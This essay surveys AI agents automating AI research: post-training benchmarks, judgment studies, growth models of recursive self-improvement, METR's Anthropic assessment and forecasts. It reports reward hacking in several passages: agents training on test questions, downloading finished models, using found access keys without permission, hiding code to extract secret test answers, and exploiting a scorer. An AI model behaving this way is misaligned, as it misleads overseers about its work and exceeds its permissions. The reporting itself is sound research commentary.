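*PostTrainBench* (2026), by Ben Rank, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues, tests whether agents can manage post-training by themselves. An agent gets a small base model, one H100 (an Nvidia data-center chip) and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. It chooses the data and the training method itself. In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2% across four base models and seven benchmarks. The developers' own post-trained releases of those models averaged 51.1%. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2%, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), whose own multi-agent system reached 39.0%.

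Newer models have come closer on version 1.2 of the benchmark. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, list its results for one base model, Qwen3-4B. The best agent was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by Fable 5.1 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3.3 | 25.3 | 53.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 13.4 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
| School mathematics | 41.9 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
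| Health questions | 13.4 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| Writing | 3.4 | 93.7 | 86.8 |
| Programming | 36.6 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| Weighted total | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 |

One way to read these totals is to ask how much of the gap between the base model and the official version the agent closed:

(trained − base) / (official − base) = (53.7 − 15.5) / (61.2 − 15.5) ≈ 0.84.

The same calculation gives about 0.36 for the best agent in March. The two versions of the test use different benchmarks and base models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement within eight months is clearly large.

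The models Fable 5.1 trained beat the official version on health, writing and programming. The comparison favors the agent, because it trains a separate model for each benchmark, while the developer had to make one model that could do everything. On competition mathematics, the agent's model scored less than half as much as the official one. The scores also depend on the scaffold. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.9 in one scaffold and 50.2 in another, a difference as large as that between some generations of models.

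Rank and colleagues also found reward hacking. Agents sometimes trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Some used access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. A person who asked for a better model and looked only at the score might not notice any of this.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to make a model better at training models. They collected 350 records of training projects, each of which had closed more than half of the gap to an official version. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China, to rate the individual decisions in each record, such as which data to use. They then trained GLM-5.3 on the records, excluding the decisions rated poor. Its score on version 1.2 rose from 36.6 to 48.2, compared with 45.6 when they included every decision.

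The records contained material related to the programming benchmark, but that benchmark contributed only about half a point to the gain of nearly 12. This experiment comes closer to recursion than the others because the skill that improved was training models. The recursion was still incomplete, however, because GLM-5.3 was training a model with four billion weights rather than its own successor.

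### Choosing what to try

OpenAI's two goals for automated research differ mainly in who chooses the research direction. Humans direct the "research intern", which OpenAI says it now has, based on its own measurements. Kahn explains that the planned "researcher" would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' agents by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results. The agents' work had grown in every phase since January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of their output. The agents also needed a lot of steering. A person had intervened at least once in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

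Anthropic tried to measure judgment more directly. It reviewed sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were given the session up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

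The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were bad and the rest strong, a model that won 64% of the bad ones and 20% of the strong ones would beat the researcher on about 24% of all decisions. Such a model would be useful for advising the researcher but would make a poor replacement. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone because the moments stayed the same. However, the judge was also a Claude model.

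Choosing a single next step is much easier than carrying a whole research problem through to an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips and full access to the internet. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

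They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, apart from one fault in the scaffold that the researchers repaired. They rented and debugged machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They started with hypotheses much like those of the human teams, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly and presented the negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. More than half of the money for model use was unspent at the end.

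The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. None of these problems seems large enough to explain scores this low. The result applies to models from the first half of 2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

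Agents show a similar weakness even when the goal is just a higher score. *TrainExplorer* found that they tend to pick a familiar training method at the start and then adjust only its details. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a strategy switch rate of 9.5%. TrainExplorer's system first lists possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers, then changes one component at a time to identify what helped. Its switch rate was 37.5%, and with the same underlying model it scored 39.0% on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7% for Claude Code. This suggests that at least part of what looks like poor judgment is a habit that a better scaffold can correct.

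### How long a task an agent can finish

The research organization METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In 2022, the horizon was about 30 seconds, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). It was about an hour and a half in March 2025 and about 12 hours a year later. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

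An agent with a 12-hour horizon completes tasks of that length only about half the time. If a project required ten such tasks in a row, and their outcomes were independent, the agent would complete the whole project about once in a thousand attempts. The odds are far better if the agent can tell when a task has failed and try again, which may be one reason agents do so well on tasks with checkable answers.

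Reward hacking makes the horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. Sometimes the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

### Whether judgment is a lasting barrier

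*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reported that AI researchers expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They seem to have been right so far. People now disagree about how much coming up with ideas matters, and how long humans will still have to do it.

Favaro and Clark, in the essay for Anthropic, think that it may not matter much. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents are good at that. If people only set the direction, which is a small share of the work, each researcher could direct far more research. They also suggest that "research taste" might be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. A team of Claude agents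 has already outperformed two human researchers on a problem in AI safety, although people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

Several of the researchers who wrote the two rejected papers take the opposite view. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they accept that agents will make quick progress on narrow, clearly measurable goals, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they don't expect this to amount to broad self-improvement. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether developers could achieve broad self-improvement without open-ended research.

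The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, offers some support to both sides. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes deep contributions from shallower ones and credits people with some of the deep ones, such as Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights that cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train much larger models. On the other hand, Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the contest's human baseline through a large automated search. The agents presumably benefited from Muon and other human discoveries already in the code. Such a search can produce steady improvement for a long time, but it may depend on someone occasionally supplying an idea like Muon.

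Much depends on whether developers can train judgment as they train programming, which requires a signal that separates good decisions from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could provide one. Their own reviewers rejected all or nearly all of the poor drafts, but the test included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

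The experiment with GLM-5.3 gives more reason to expect judgment to improve. Training on decisions that had passed a quality check made the model a better trainer, and Zheng and colleagues found the largest improvements in choices such as what the small model should learn and from which data. GLM-5.3 had helped to judge which decisions were good, so the ratings of its later choices are somewhat circular, though this doesn't affect the higher benchmark scores. Together with the rising results in Anthropic's next-step study, the experiment makes a permanent barrier look unlikely. It is weaker evidence of how soon models will overcome it, because each of those 350 projects ended with a score after a few hours on one chip. The human teams behind the two NeurIPS papers had worked on their questions for months, and a model would have far fewer examples of such long projects to learn from.

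## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

If agents learn to choose good research directions and can carry a project through to a finished successor, the speed of progress will depend on how much extra research each improvement makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is to find. In the example of the ten-day versions, these two effects canceled out exactly. Economists have a standard model of the two effects, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why steady growth seems to need more and more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applied that model to AI.

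### The growth model

The model tracks the efficiency of AI software, *A*. If developers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, *A* doubles. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Research makes *A* grow, at a rate given by

g = R^λ × A^(−β).

(The full formula also has a constant, which only sets the units.) The other symbols have these meanings:

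- *g* is the growth rate of *A*, or how much it rises per year in proportion to its present level.
- *R* is research effort, which combines the labor of people and AI systems with the compute for their experiments.
- *λ* (lambda) is the effect of extra effort. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort brings twice the growth. It is usually lower, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
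- *β* (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.

For *g* to stay constant, R^λ has to grow by a factor of 2^β each time *A* doubles, to make up for the harder ideas. This means *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). One doubling of research effort is therefore enough for λ/β doublings of software efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*.

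Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do about twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the formula gives

g = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

The growth rate therefore rises as the software improves if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, each improvement takes longer to arrive than the last.

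The difference soon becomes enormous. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year and *λ* were 1:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| All five | 31 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

If *r* were 2, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. No real system can become infinitely efficient, so *r* would eventually have to drop below 1, but the formula doesn't show when.

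AI can still speed up research when the value is below 1. If a company adds many capable agents to its staff, *R* jumps and progress speeds up, then slows again as the easy ideas run out. The company could have a year or two of unusually fast progress this way without self-sustaining acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar boundary with a model that includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on research. The transition occurs where the gains outweigh the rising difficulty. This point need not match any particular level of intelligence, so even Good's ultraintelligent machine might not set off an intelligence explosion.

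### Estimates of the returns to research

If growth has been fairly steady, one can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, but neither rate is well known. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly efficiency growth, including 2.5-fold for pre-training at the largest scale, 3-fold for pre-training in general, and 10-fold for pre-training, post-training and everything else combined. They also cite estimates that the staff of leading companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold.

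If research effort has tripled each year, an efficiency growth of 2.5-fold gives

r = ln 2.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.83,

which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. A growth of 3-fold gives exactly 1, and 10-fold gives 2.1. The published figures thus cover everything from a loop that fades to one that runs away. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organization Forethought, used a central value of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

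More years of data may not narrow this range by much. The research organization Epoch AI warned in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the measured progress may come from better training data. Much of it may also come from a few changes that save more compute in larger training runs, which would be bad for a loop with fixed hardware because part of the past gains would have depended on hardware growth.

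### Labor without more compute

So far *R* has been a single quantity, but agents add only labor. Testing their ideas takes compute. Ryan Greenblatt suggested a formula for how the two combine in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Labor and compute are multiples of their starting levels. With four times the labor and the same compute, software progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. With four times as much of both, it is 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast. A company that makes its researchers four times as fast but buys no more chips for their experiments gets just over half the rate of progress it would get by also quadrupling its compute.

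"Four times the labor" means every employee gets four hours of work done in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Four times as many employees would help less, because they would have to divide the work and keep each other informed. A claim of four times the labor is also much stronger than a claim that a particular task now takes a quarter of the time, because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

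Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to software and a third to larger training runs, so overall progress doubles when software progress is 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). According to the formula, that takes 5.3 times the labor. But the exponents are rough guesses, and Greenblatt finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. Doubling overall progress would take 3.7 times the labor if labor's exponent is 0.7, and 21 times if it is 0.3. Anthropic has suggested around 40 times, which Greenblatt considers far too high.

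The formula also raises the value of *r* needed for acceleration. With experiment compute fixed, only labor grows with *A*, and research effort rises as A^0.55. The loop then accelerates only if 0.55 × *r* is above 1, so *r* has to be above about 1.8 instead of 1. Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 meets the original condition but not this one, so the role of compute is a main point of dispute.

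### Amdahl's law and the dispute over experiments

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a share *p* of the time goes into the part that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Say that a research project takes 100 days, of which the researchers work for 80 and wait 20 for experiments to finish. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, a speedup of 3.6. If the work took no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never go more than five times as fast.

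Greenblatt's formula has no such ceiling. Yet at present levels of assistance the two are hard to tell apart:

| Speedup of labor | Greenblatt's formula | Amdahl's law, with 20% waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | 44.7 | 5.0 |

A company whose researchers work ten times as fast would see nearly the same progress either way, so it could not use that progress to predict what would happen if they worked a hundred times as fast. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

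The answer depends largely on how far labor can replace experiments. Researchers with much more time to think can look for bugs before they start a run, stop a hopeless one early and use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. While one experiment runs they can work on another, so the 20 days of waiting aren't entirely lost. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If that requirement fell as fast as *A* rose, the supply of experiments would keep pace with the labor, and the threshold for *r* would drop back from 1.8 to 1. Forethought's researchers have used such arguments to defend the possibility of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI progress accelerates sharply on existing hardware.

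Sceptics answer that experiments have to grow along with the models. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding this out takes a large training run. Larger experiments then use up the savings from better software, because a company that can train last year's model for a third of the price still wants to know what works for next year's larger one.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which measures how readily companies replace one with the other when their relative prices change. At a value of 1, the formula has the same form as Greenblatt's. Below 1, a fixed amount of compute imposes a ceiling, much as in Amdahl's law, and above 1, labor can largely replace compute.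 They found that the two replace each other easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

The study covers only four companies and their results differ widely, so the question remains almost as open as before. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* sensibly calls for experiments to settle it. A company could, for example, give similar research teams very different amounts of compute for a few months and compare what they achieve. The answer also matters outside the companies, because a loop that needs no new chips could concentrate economic and military power in a few hands before anyone else had time to react.

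### Is the loop strong enough now?

The condition *r* > 1 leaves out the fact that more efficient software helps research only if it leads to more capable models. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1%, and the percentage by which capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

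They measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. By their calculation, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggested about 9% since coding agents came into use, so the loop was roughly 60% as strong as it would need to be. The gain per point also seemed to be rising. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short July note about the paper, called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring, given how uncertain *r* alone is.

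An acceleration could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves only one of two necessary processes. If each accounts for half the cost of training, making one free would only double efficiency. For example, AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix program used to train Gemini, but even an instant version could have saved only about 5% of the training time. Some programs are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

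Another possibility is that AI gets rapidly better at research tasks with checkable answers while its other abilities lag behind. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, so it could accelerate without much effect on, say, medicine or the wider economy.

All of this assumes a fixed number of chips, but a successful company can buy more. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's quarterly bill for computing had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. This loop can make progress accelerate even if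 progress from software alone would slow down. It is slower than the software loop, though, because it requires manufacturing chips and building data centers. It also makes an acceleration driven by AI research hard to identify, because revenue and computing power are growing at the same time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best attempt to measure the effect inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or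 to unreleased models. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis but didn't pay it. METR is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

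The interval covers only statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, such as counting different models, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for this lower figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

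The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and steady progress before and after. Adding the internal models, whose scores outsiders can't check, raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes the single-jump reading much harder to defend.

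METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to the same article.

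These last judgments are the hardest to evaluate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. Readers can see how METR arrived at 1.9, but they mostly have to trust METR on the 80% and the absence of bottlenecks.

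Even a true doubling wouldn't settle whether *r* is above 1, because a one-time jump from adding capable agents would look the same for a while. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the pace keeps rising when staff and compute grow no faster than before. One year of data from a company whose compute spending quadruples annually can't show that.

### How much of the acceleration comes from compute

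METR ruled out only training compute, which is different from research compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues from this distinction in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company gives them more compute for experiments. If labor and research compute rise by the same factor, then under Greenblatt's exponents labor accounts for 55% of the resulting speedup and compute for 45%. AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half.

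Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, gives the breakdown as 44% for AI, 36% for compute and 20% unexplained. The first two figures come from splitting METR's 80% in a 55:45 ratio. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which fits Tadepalli's account well.

The calculation assumes that the next chip always costs the same. But a company has to buy it in a tight market or take it from training or paying customers, so it may expand its experiments by less than calculated. Still, for the 80% figure to hold, costs would have to rise steeply, by about two and a half times for every doubling of research compute. Anthropic might also have been slow to reassign its chips, but Tadepalli finds this implausible because deciding who gets the compute is among the most important things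 such a company does.

Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a rational company would do, rather than measuring it. You's spending figures show that Anthropic had far more compute to distribute, but they include the chips that serve customers. The disagreement is also partly about how to count the effect of the extra research compute. Anthropic would have had less reason to buy that compute without AI assistance, so METR could fairly have counted its effect as caused by AI. This may be the better way to forecast what Anthropic will do next year, but it doesn't suit a loop on fixed hardware, which wouldn't have the extra compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, a group of agents that became four times as productive but had no new chips would get a speedup of 2.1, not 4.

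### What follows if the acceleration compounds

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, drew much more dramatic conclusions from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned backward from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Since training compute kept growing at its old pace, software progress must have sped up by more than two, perhaps by two to three times.
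2. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, each has an exponent of one half, and the speedup of labor is the square of this, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes an ever larger speedup. By now it may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times with their internal models, which Cotra took as support. Earlier estimates were far lower. Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 times after the Mythos Preview system card was released. In July, Kwa (2026) derived a figure above 2 in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, based on how much code Anthropic's engineers were merging and assuming the code was no worse or wordier than before. Stronger models and differences in definitions and methods each explain some of the rise.

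If researchers already do a year's work in little more than a month, the models they build should speed them up further. Cotra wrote that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

The extrapolation rests on several assumptions, and the one about experiment compute is the easiest to test. Cotra's second step squares the speedup because it assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute rose in step with labor, no squaring is needed, and speeding up labor two to three times would explain the same progress. The present loop would then be much weaker than it looks and would depend more on someone continuing to buy chips. The extrapolation also assumes that the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, but one of METR's analyses gave a factor as low as 1.1.

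Compounding is a further assumption. Cotra acknowledges in the third step that ideas get harder to find. A total loop strength above 1 means that the growing speedup outpaces this difficulty, but nobody has a good enough estimate of that strength to support a date within a year. However, METR looked for bottlenecks and reported none for the next twelve months, which should count as some evidence even though the details are redacted.

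### Kaplan on training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

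This strengthens the case for a software loop in two ways. First, if a model needed less compute than outsiders thought, its software must have been more efficient than they thought. If the errors are larger for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has also grown faster than they thought, and the estimates of *r* based on public data are too low. Second, a larger role for software reduces the labor needed to double overall progress. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling takes 5.3 times the labor if software is responsible for two thirds of progress, but 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times, if software is responsible for all of it.

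But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final models with little compute and still run a very large number of experiments to learn how. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. The modest size of Claude's training runs is therefore not evidence that agents with few chips could have discovered the same methods. Tadepalli's question about research compute remains open, though Anthropic could answer it with a single graph.

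### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do all this research, and some have moved their dates earlier during 2026. In February, Thomas Kwa used a model with only eight parameters to predict when AI would do 99% of AI research and development, according to METR's *Notes*. In November, Benjamin Todd made one of the boldest predictions by extending the trend in Anthropic's data on its own automation.

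| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kwa, in METR's notes | 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032 |
| May 2026 | Clark | By the end of 2028, a chance of 60% or more that an AI system can build a better version of itself when told to |
| November 2026 | Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year |
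| November 2026 | Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds as in a naive extrapolation |

These forecasts are about different events. A system could do 99% of the research, but by Amdahl's law the 1% left to people might still take up most of the time. A system could also build a slightly better successor when asked, as Clark predicts, without the successor after that arriving any sooner. Superintelligence would take a long chain of improvements, and Cotra's date for it depends on an assumption, so it is a weaker claim than a prediction.

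The November forecasts are also less independent than they look, because both start from data that Anthropic chose to collect and release. Both could be wrong for the same reason, for example if the company's benchmarks overstate how well its models handle open-ended work. Todd forecasts that Claude will lead research within months of an experiment in which agents failed to do so, although that experiment used models from the first half of the year.

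Still, forecasts of slow progress have been less accurate this year. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's central estimate is well above that. Greenblatt had also said that if Anthropic's employees really did work four times as fast, the median date for AI to match people at AI research would move from about five years away to about two and a half, or roughly the end of 2028. Clark gives the same date, and it no longer requires an especially optimistic reading of the evidence. It does assume that the acceleration lasts for two more years and that Anthropic can keep getting the chips it needs.

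## What many linked copies can and cannot add

In the growth model, more agents mean more labor. How much more depends on how well the copies work together, so ten copies of the shop's agent may not do ten times the work of one.

### What copies offer and what they cost

A company can double a team of agents by starting more instances, each as skilled as the first. To double a human research team, it has to find and train new people, some of whom will be worse than the ones it already has. The instances can also work day and night on different parts of a problem and read each other's complete notes and code.

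Upgrades also spread faster among copies than among people. If one instance writes a better search tool, the others can use the file within seconds. New weights take longer because the files are large. A model with 72 billion weights takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and downloading that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes more than three hours. But each machine needs only one download per upgrade.

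Copies of one model are equally skilled, but they also tend to produce the same ideas, so the tenth may only repeat what the first has already tried. Somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. Ten copies also produce ten times as many results to check, and if one copy misses a mistake, the other nine probably will too.

### Nine agents on one research problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of nine Claude agents working on an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to mark its answers. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one four billion, and their task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score was the share of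 the performance gap that a method recovered:

(result − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model),

where the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, posted its findings to a shared forum and could download the others' code.

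People did more than set the direction, though Anthropic described that as their only meaningful role. They chose the problem, supplied working code for the earlier methods, and put a lot of effort into data and scoring that would be hard to cheat. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these different starting directions, the nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, and their score rose more slowly and ended lower. Asking Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance didn't prevent this, because most of those ideas were alike too.

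The comparison of 97% with 23% is biased toward the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly practicing on the test. Some kept whichever training run had scored well by luck, and some worked out hidden answers from changes in the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks.

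The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new data. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, within the noise. They suspect they adapted it badly, and it wasn't the agents' best method, so this single failure doesn't show much. In an August follow-up on reducing faults such as deception, Anthropic reported that the agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat the ideas of experienced researchers. That result is encouraging, but it concerns a different problem.

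### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down and reach infinite speed. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. While working on the problem, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and produces.

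If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, their combined running time would be about a century. The company's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens written across all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share of that is about $6.5 million.

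The agents did the mathematics, but OpenAI's staff steered the search. They chose the problems and gave some groups the versions that called for a proof and others the versions that called for a disproof. They also included easier problems, such as a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and showed them the Euler solution. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's best insights and pass them on. The successful group had received such help.

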